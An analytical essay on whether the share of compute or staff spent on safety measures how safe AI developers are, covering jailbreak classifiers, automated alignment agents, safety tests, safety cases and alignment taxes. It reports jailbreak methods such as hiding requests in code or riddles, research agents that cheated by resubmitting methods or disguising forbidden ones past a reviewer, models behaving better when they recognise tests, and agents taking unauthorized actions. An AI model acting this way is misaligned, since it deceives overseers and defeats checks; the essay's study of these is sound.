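Safety resources reduce risk only if the research and safeguards they produce work and somebody uses them. Suppose two developers of the same size devote 10 and 4 units of resources to safety research. The first gets useful results from a fifth of its work and applies half of them, which gives it 1 unit of working safeguards. The second gets useful results from half of its work and applies them all, which gives it 2 units, although its safety share is less than half the first developer's.

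Some projects fail because their results could not have changed anyone's decision, and others because they lack people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes research on known faults in models as a slow loop in which a researcher proposes a training method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable. The paper identifies the researcher's time as the bottleneck. A developer that doubled such a team's chips without hiring anyone would double the team's share of compute but might gain very little.

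Returns on safety work also diminish. The fiftieth test for a dangerous ability may only confirm what earlier tests revealed. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that larger sets of training examples did not produce better safety scores. Jones's estimate of how much society should spend on AI safety is also sensitive to diminishing returns.

Risk can also grow faster than the effort to control it. A developer that doubles its safety work while its models become four times as dangerous has probably not kept up, even if safety's share of its budget or compute has risen.

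### A safeguard that became much cheaper

Anthropic has published results for two generations of its safeguard classifiers, which makes them a good test of whether safeguards that use fewer resources protect less. The classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives an answer it was trained to refuse. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

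In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution (separate from the moral guidelines for Claude). A language model used the list to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples, which the team varied with translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check each request and one to check the answer as it was being written, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

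For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of compute, so this strong safeguard was hardly usable as it stood.

An improved, more practical version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference. Human testers spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show how much protection the extra compute provided in the improved version.

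Attackers later found ways around this design. Some scattered a harmful request through a long piece of computer code, and others had the model answer in riddles or code words that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded in three steps:

1. They replaced the request classifier with one that reads the question and answer together, and dropped the separate check on answers. This was safer but cost 50% more.
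2. They put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reached the expensive one.
3. They replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The table gives their results. A serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

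| System | Compute cost, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| With a probe in front | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older system's compute overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's added compute at roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4.0. The two figures are consistent, since 3.5% of the older system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less compute to run.

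The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the older system's rate, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between tests. Still, the newest system is unlikely to be much weaker than the old one, and it may well be stronger. Anthropic claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop from the older system in the table is about a third.

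This reduction in compute would lower the safety share of a company that counts classifiers as safety. If serving customers takes 100 units of compute, the 2025 version adds 23.7 units and makes up 19% of the new total. The later version adds 1 unit and makes up 1%. At Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, 8% of all compute could count as safety, and classifiers use half of that. If their compute use fell in the same proportion as that of Anthropic's classifiers, the safety share would drop to about 4.2%, with no loss of protection.

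If the company had kept the expensive classifiers, it would have reported a higher safety share and deserved less credit. A supporter of safety shares could fairly argue that it should have spent the savings on other safety work, since serious risks surely remain, but that is a criticism of how it used the savings.

A developer may also need more safety input because its models can do more damage, as has happened at OpenAI. The company used to concentrate its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. *Exstill* (2026) describes how OpenAI then extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, which takes significant compute. The extra monitoring is probably worthwhile, but OpenAI's customers are not necessarily safer than they were with a weaker model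 that was monitored less closely.

### Safety research by AI agents

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of the research themselves. They set teams of five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten faults in small open models:

- agreeing with a user against the truth (sycophancy)
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
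- deceiving people
- making claims that a source does not support
- treating people differently because of their social group
- revealing private information
- exploiting flaws in a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

A team of five agents worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked its code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip, received a score from a separate evaluator, and shared the result with the other four. Agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test data. The rules also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

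For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The team then asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team ran for them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

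Chen and colleagues say the contest should not be read as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again after each score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Experienced researchers would probably have fixed some of these failures with a few rounds of trial and error.

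The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes about 75 hours on one chip, excluding the compute for testing the models and running the agents.

This further weakens headcount as a measure, since it leaves out the agents that each person directs. A share of compute would also miss most of the change, because 75 chip-hours is trivial for a large developer. A laboratory could increase its output of this kind of research many times over while both percentages barely changed.

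But the experiment does not show that safety staff are dispensable, because the agents worked to improve results on tests that people had built or chosen, and there is no test for a fault that nobody has noticed. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their performance in 30 further runs, which suggests that people contribute more by finding faults than by proposing fixes. A developer that replaced half of its safety staff with agents might fix known faults faster but discover fewer new ones.

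In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent's solution used about 2,400 training examples, while published training recipes for two open models used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million human or automated comparisons. The agent did not replace Anthropic's whole process, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the score covers only the ten faults. Still, the amount of training data would have been a very poor guide to the result.

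More research output can also fail to improve safety, and it can even do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce convincing alignment research with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Many questions in alignment depend on judgments that are hard to check, and a large body of flawed research could lead a developer to release an unsafe system in the belief that it is safe.

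Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by choosing faults with measurable scores. Even so, their monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. Both tricks would be easier in research that nobody knows how to score.

### What safety tests measure

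Inputs are an unreliable guide to safety, and the obvious alternative is to test the models. However, a test described as a safety test may mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked dozens of tests for this problem. Its title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the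 other.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
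| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's view | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the top five tests in the table tracked capability at least as well as an ordinary capability test did. QuALITY and GPQA are included because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. At the other end of the table, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

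A test's subject was a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlated with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, mixes ambiguous questions with clear ones that can be answered from the accompanying text. The clear questions check whether a model can read the text, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

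A more capable model can be safer in some ways. If it repeats fewer medical myths, patients benefit whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. TruthfulQA is therefore worth keeping, but this benefit doesn't justify crediting its results to safety work. The same gain in capability may also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack, which TruthfulQA does not measure.

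The models in the study are also at least two years old, and a test that separated safety from capability in 2024 may no longer do so. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by testing the same model before and after a safety intervention. They also checked the model's general abilities, so a better safety score was unlikely to come from greater capability. A developer could publish such results for its main safety projects, and readers would learn more from them about what the work achieved than from its share of compute.

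A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 2% of all tests. If its successor has the same fault but recognises 95% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.5%. The successor would appear four times as safe, although it would misbehave just as often with customers.

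The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants companies to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress. In their trial on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice a test. These checks help, but they depend on detecting whether a model has noticed a test, and a more capable model may give fewer signs of it.

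### Conditions instead of percentages

A regulator could also ask a developer to show that a particular system is safe enough, however much the developer spends on safety. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for an AI agent might claim that the agent cannot escape from its test environment, explain why, and support this with the results of attempted escapes.

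On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits they will be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

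OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The executives in charge of a run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still be unsafe to release.

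By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before it reached customers. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

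A safety case addresses the weakness of a share. Whether a company spent 3% or 25% of its compute on safety, it could go ahead if it had a sound explanation of why its model would stay contained, and would have to stop if it did not. But the managers with the vetoes work for the company and probably want the run to succeed. A well-written case can also contain an error that nobody notices. Outside reviewers would reduce the conflict of interest more than the risk of unnoticed errors.

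The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader measure, the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give each developer letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The experts can consider things that no percentage captures, such as whether a company's safety plan makes sense. The grades also depend on how the experts weigh a good written policy against poor model behaviour, and a company can improve a policy much faster than it can improve a model.

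### What outsiders can see before harm

Supporters of safety shares can still reply, with good reason, that inputs are visible before a disaster. A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If a company goes n years without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk was below about 3/n. Showing that it was below 1% would take roughly 300 years. The AI Futures Project's ceiling is much looser, at a 1% chance per month, but confirming it would still take about 25 years, and by then the company would have replaced its models many times.

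The reply is weaker for common harms. If someone checks, a developer with millions of users can find out within weeks whether a new model gives worse medical advice or helps more people commit fraud. A regulator has little reason to rely on spending figures for these harms.

Before a catastrophe, tests of a safeguard can give better evidence of its effectiveness than the resources spent on it. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the new classifiers before any terrorist did, and their results give a much better idea of the protection than the 1% compute overhead does. Attempts to break containment, tests by outsiders and before-and-after comparisons also produce evidence in advance. These methods can mislead, especially when a model recognises a test, but unlike a share of compute, they provide evidence about whether a safeguard works.

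Safety inputs are most informative when they are very low. Somebody has to design the tests, attack the safeguards and read the results, and even a laboratory with thousands of agents needs people to decide what to look for. If a developer of leading models has two or three safety staff and almost no compute for them, as one count suggests is true of xAI, outsiders can reasonably doubt that it has done this work, though the developer could answer them by publishing the results.

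## Whether the cost of aligning advanced AI is a share of anything

Very low spending on safety is a reason to doubt a developer, but it is much harder to say how much would be enough. One possible standard is the alignment tax, which is what a developer would have to spend or give up to align its models. A safety share measures what the developer has spent. Neither figure can be inferred from the other, because a developer may bear only part of the tax, or bear it in ways that a safety budget doesn't record.

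### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, divides the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. Leike would measure it by the extra compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers for a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, assuming every task takes the same compute. (Leike gives 40%, but that includes the first answer, which the unaligned model would also have to write.) The tax can also be negative. Leike thinks most of OpenAI's customers would probably have preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of the same size, even if OpenAI had used a lot of extra compute on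 the unaligned model's answers.

The development tax covers researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, although the training itself took under 2% of GPT-3's compute. He thinks most of this cost had little to do with the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. If the larger model also cost ten times as much, the same work would have come to 0.5 to 2% of its cost. He adds that in practice companies put more effort into aligning larger models because they have more money at stake.

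The third kind is delay. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product. By the time Leike wrote, it could do the same for a new model in three, because it could reuse much of the data and code. But he expects these techniques to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. The time saved on them would then be a poor guide to how long their replacements will take.

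A safety share captures most of the development tax and little of the other two. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made it less useful for some legitimate purposes, and competitors with fewer restrictions gained more users. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways, but he thinks a performance tax of even 10% could be prohibitive in a competitive market. If such a tax reduced a company's yearly revenue from $20 billion to $18 billion, its safety budget would not include the $2 billion loss.

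A very high tax can also produce a modest share of the total cost. Leike imagines AI systems that do the alignment research for each new model. Suppose this research would cost 1% as much as developing the new model if unaligned systems did it, but aligned systems need 11 times as much compute. The tax on the research systems is then 1,000%, yet the research costs 11% as much as developing the new model. If the same tax applied to the whole model, alignment would make up 91% of the total cost.

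Leike's calculation works only if each generation's performance tax is not much higher than the last one's. Otherwise the taxes compound, and five successive increases of 10% come to 61%.

### A tax that varies with capability

The amount of safety work a system needs probably depends on how capable it is. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, describes this as a curve that plots the safety investment needed to avert the danger against the level of capability.

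For some problems, the required investment levels off. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could apply them to any noisy signal with little extra work. For other problems it keeps rising, as in computer security, where every advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Many problems combine the two, with a major solution followed by smaller amounts of work that never end. A constant safety share is enough only if the necessary safety investment stays in proportion to the investment in capability.

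The invented figures below show what aligning a model might cost, with the safety share of the combined total in brackets.

| How the cost behaves | Model costing $1 billion | Model costing $10 billion | Model costing $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $1 billion (50%) | $1 billion (9%) | $1 billion (1%) |
| Proportional | $100 million (9%) | $1 billion (9%) | $10 billion (9%) |
| Steeply rising | $10 million (1%) | $1 billion (9%) | $100 billion (50%) |
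| No known method | No price | No price | No price |

A developer that has just aligned the $10 billion model cannot tell from its 9% share which of the first three rows describes its costs. If a regulator then required 9% for the $100 billion model, the developer would spend $10 billion on safety. That would be ten times what it needs if the cost of alignment is fixed, and a tenth of what it needs if the cost rises steeply.

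In the last row, the developer can spend 9% or 90% and still not have an aligned model. The only safe choice is to leave the model unbuilt or unused until somebody finds a method, so the cost is everything the model would have earned in the meantime. Leike considers a related case, in which a fixed amount of research would solve the problem for good. Success then depends on whether humanity can raise the total in time, and the percentage of any developer's budget is irrelevant. If the solution costs $20 billion and $100 billion is available, even doubling the cost does no great harm.

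A rising tax also requires more new safety spending than it appears to, because Cotton-Barratt's curve compares cumulative spending on safety with cumulative spending on capability. Suppose the capability total grows from $100 billion to $200 billion while the safety total required grows from 10% to 30% of it. The safety total must then rise from $10 billion to $60 billion, so developers have to spend $50 billion on safety while they spend another $100 billion on capability. Safety makes up a third of spending during this period, but only 23% of the cumulative total at the end.

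Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether companies and governments can coordinate to pay the tax. A peak would also be harder to meet if it came suddenly or lasted a long time. The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept. Engineers who understand a danger well can often reduce the risk further by adding backups at modest cost. But if they don't know how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, a tenfold reduction in risk could require a large increase in spending.

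In a second post, *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) suggests that the peak will come when AI is somewhat, but not yet vastly, more capable than people at research and strategy. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power, and the laboratories would be watching for it. Much later, researchers will probably know how to build minds that need little supervision. In between, AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure.

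If AI makes compute more productive in one kind of research than the other, the share that safety needs could change a lot. Suppose safety needs one unit of research for every nine on capability. If compute is equally productive in both, safety should get 10% of it. If AI makes compute three times as productive in capability research as in safety research, safety should get 25%, and a laboratory that stayed at 10% would fall behind. If safety research has the threefold advantage instead, 3.6% is enough.

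Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about where the peak lies. The later decline depends partly on AI becoming good at questions that experiments can't settle. In a comment on the post, Will Aldred gave a 30 to 40% chance that superintelligent AI would have enough philosophical competence without special effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs only a weaker kind of competence, which developers could train on questions with known answers. If even that proves difficult, the tax may stay high for much longer. Either way, the share that was enough for 2026 models is a poor guide to what later models will need.

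### Costs outside the safety budget

Some of the alignment tax on developers in 2026 was lost time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks and that Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to reveal a temporary pause. After three incidents involving its models, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that some of these environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic counts evaluations as safety work, so halting some of them may even have lowered its safety share.

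On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The start moved from November to January, and the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects are continuing.

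Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens of earlier transfers. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at the company, so on that disputed count, the transfer would nearly double the number. The share of staff working on safety would clearly reflect the transfer but not the six-week delay. Amodei considers the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

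An invented case shows how much a percentage can miss. A laboratory spends $10 billion a year on R&D, including $1 billion on safety, and then delays a model that would have added $10 billion a year to its profit. Six weeks of that profit is

$10 billion × 6/52 ≈ $1.15 billion.

The laboratory has given up about $2.15 billion for safety but reports a share of 10%. A competitor that spent $2.15 billion of an R&D budget of the same size on safety and released its model on time would report 21.5%, although both had given up the same amount.

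The $1.15 billion figure is correct if the profit is lost for good, for example because a successor will replace the model on a fixed date. If the whole sequence of models moves back by six weeks, the laboratory mostly earns the same money later. At a 10% annual return, waiting six weeks for $10 billion costs about $115 million. If customers leave for a competitor in the meantime and never return, the delay could cost much more than $1.15 billion. The laboratory's own accountants would have to guess which of these had happened.

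Withheld models also distort the figures. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited the internal use of another while testing continued, IANS reports. The company had already paid to train these models. That spending presumably counts as capability research, so it stays in the denominator and lowers the safety share, while the sales Anthropic gives up appear nowhere. According to Gan, the company mentions delayed releases and limited availability in its stock-market filing, but does not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need to check how it pays for safety.

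Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one, and Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work. If a laboratory produced a better research model every 90 days and couldn't start on the next one without it, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would halve the pace. The wait uses no safety compute beyond what researchers need to examine the model.

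In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, treats a safety budget as everything useful that a developer gives up for safety. At the extreme, this includes not training or releasing a model. The budget could be measured as lost speed, relative to how fast the developer would progress if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A developer that accepts a 20% loss of speed needs 12.5 months to make ten months' progress, whether the delay comes from monitoring, transferring staff or pausing.

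The loss of speed is still a percentage, and it measures sacrifice much better than a share of compute does, but it doesn't measure safety. As Redwood Research points out, a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may choose the measures that satisfy these groups rather than the ones that reduce risk most. It could then lose a fifth of its speed and gain very little protection.

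### What Gan's model assumes

Gan has built the most detailed model of how a safety share might affect the risk of catastrophe. It covers an imagined 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. The model's laboratory starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

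The danger in any month depends on how capable the AI is, how quickly it is improving and how much the laboratory has learned about safety:

danger = (h + k × p) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of keeping AI at its current level for another month, k is the danger that comes with each step up in capability, p is the pace of those steps, and S is safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves all later danger, so knowledge gained early protects the laboratory for longer.

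The laboratory gains knowledge at a monthly rate of

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)),

where s is the safety share of compute. At 5%, the bracket equals 1, and after 18 months the accumulated knowledge has cut the danger by almost four fifths. Doubling the share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. With no safety compute at all, learning would continue at half speed, because the laboratory can still learn by studying the models it has released.

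In the main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at the starting shares. Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services over the period. The highest constant safety share within this limit is 14.8%, which reduces the chance to about 58%. The best schedule starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale, which reduces the chance to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

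These figures follow from risks that Gan assumed. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the 25% is a lower alternative. Gan set the speed of learning so that a 12-month pause at the beginning, with the safety share still at 5%, would reduce the 75% to 40%. The 40% was the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regime of safety cases, which Gan represented as a pause. The model can show how these judgements fit together, but it is not independent evidence that extra safety compute would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 24 points.

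It does show why timing matters. Devoting 25.8% of compute to safety at first and 5% later, with the switch after about 12 months on the model's growth path, reduces the chance of catastrophe to 52%. That is more than five percentage points lower than with a constant 14.8%, even though the schedule uses roughly 5% less safety compute in total. An auditor who visited in month 15 would find only 5% of compute going to safety, the same as at a laboratory that had never devoted more.

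### Share or amount

Front-loading takes little compute in this model, partly because learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount. Five per cent of the laboratory's compute in month 18 is eight times as much as 5% at the start, but it produces knowledge at the same rate. A high share therefore takes the least compute in the early months.

Gan also tests a version in which the part of safety research that uses compute becomes more productive as the total amount grows. The table compares this assumption with others, using the same two constant shares for each.

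| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe with 5% on safety | Chance with 14.5% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 58% |
| Learning also grows with the amount of compute | 59% | 35% |
| Research is one and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |

The second row differs from the first only in whether the amount of compute matters. At a 5% share, that change lowers the risk almost as much as nearly tripling the share does in the main case. Across the table, a laboratory that devotes 14.5% to safety could face a risk of 31% or 97%. Even in a model built around shares, we can infer little about the risk from the share alone.

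Yet a regulator who commits early to a constant share still loses little in most versions of Gan's model. In the ten of 13 versions where safety work does not advance capability, the chosen share performs within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant share a fully informed regulator could have picked. But this comparison covers only constant shares, and the front-loaded schedule in the main case beats the best of them by almost seven points. The gap can also be small when the risk is enormous, as in the fourth row, where hardly any affordable share would have helped.

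The result changes when safety work also speeds up capability research. A regulator who doesn't know this can then lose up to 5.9 points at the same limit on lost services. With the spillover, better models reach customers sooner and make up for some of the services they lost, so an informed regulator could require more safety work within that limit. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute helps capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio in its projection. Techniques such as RLHF have often served both purposes, so this spillover may well be the normal case.

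### If safety has to keep pace

There is a good argument that a share is the natural measure. If every new ability gives a model new ways to do harm, a lab that makes twice as much progress in capability has to make roughly twice as much in safety. Computer security works somewhat like this. A fixed sum would soon be too small, while a share grows with the activity that creates the danger.

The compute needed for experiments also supports the argument. Suppose a safety team needs 1,000 test runs to understand a model. If the next model takes ten times as much compute to run, the same 1,000 tests need ten times as much compute. If the rest of the laboratory's compute has also grown tenfold, the safety share stays constant. Monitoring similarly takes more compute as the number of agents and customers to watch grows. This gives some support to Gan's assumption that a fixed share produces about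 the same learning each month, however much compute the laboratory has.

A minimum share also doesn't have to match the tax exactly. On Cotton-Barratt's curve, a developer that always spends 10% of its capability investment on safety is protected as long as the requirement stays below 10%. Regulators who don't know the shape of the curve might reasonably set a share they expect to be too high most of the time, and accept some waste in exchange for a simple rule.

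The argument is convincing for routine testing and monitoring. It is weaker for research, because a method one team discovers can protect models of many sizes, and its cost need not grow with the cost of the models. A constant share could also leave a laboratory badly short at the peak, when it would most need the protection.

Some safety work takes time that money cannot replace. Cotton-Barratt notes that researchers may be unable to start on some problems until models reach a certain capability, and may then need time to think. Suppose a new kind of deception appears in a model, and researchers need four months to understand it. If the next model arrives in three months, the laboratory will not be ready, even if it devotes all its compute to the problem. Postponing the next model by a month would help more than any increase in the safety share.

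Extra time helps only if the laboratory uses it to learn something. In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each advance, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure adds more danger than the learning removes.

### Evidence that would decide between them

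A developer could choose a fixed level of protection, such as the number of hours skilled attackers need to break a safeguard, and record what it costs to reach that level with each new model. If the cost stays flat in dollars, a dollar amount is the better measure. If it grows in step with spending on capability, a share is better, and if it grows faster, no constant share will be enough for long. The added compute for Anthropic's safeguard classifiers fell from about 24% to 1%, which is evidence against a constant share, but the classifiers protect against only one kind of misuse.

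Separating the effects of compute and time would take a different experiment. A laboratory could give the same alignment problem to 50 AI agents for five hours and to five agents for 50 hours, with equal compute for each group. If both groups did equally well, chip-hours would matter more than elapsed time. If the smaller group did much better, the work would depend on learning from one result before trying the next. Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which five agents shared their results for up to 48 hours, could test this with few changes, but only for faults that people already know how to score.

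Anthropic's delay could provide rougher evidence from a real laboratory if the company published what it wants its safety and security work to achieve by January, then reported which targets it met and how much staff time and compute each one took. If the extra staff finished some tasks in days while other tasks still had no results in January, outsiders would learn which parts of the work more resources can speed up and which need time. Without targets set in advance, the company could declare itself satisfied on any date. It is also changing several things at once, so the results would not show what six weeks alone had achieved.

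The hardest thing to measure is how much a piece of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan lists this among the measurements needed to test the model, along with research compute, customer use, idle capacity and progress in capability, and warns that counting publications or evaluation tasks is not the same as measuring the reduction in risk. A company could log most of the other measurements today. To measure the reduction in risk, it would have to rely on experts' estimates before and after the work, and experts already disagree widely about how large the risk is.
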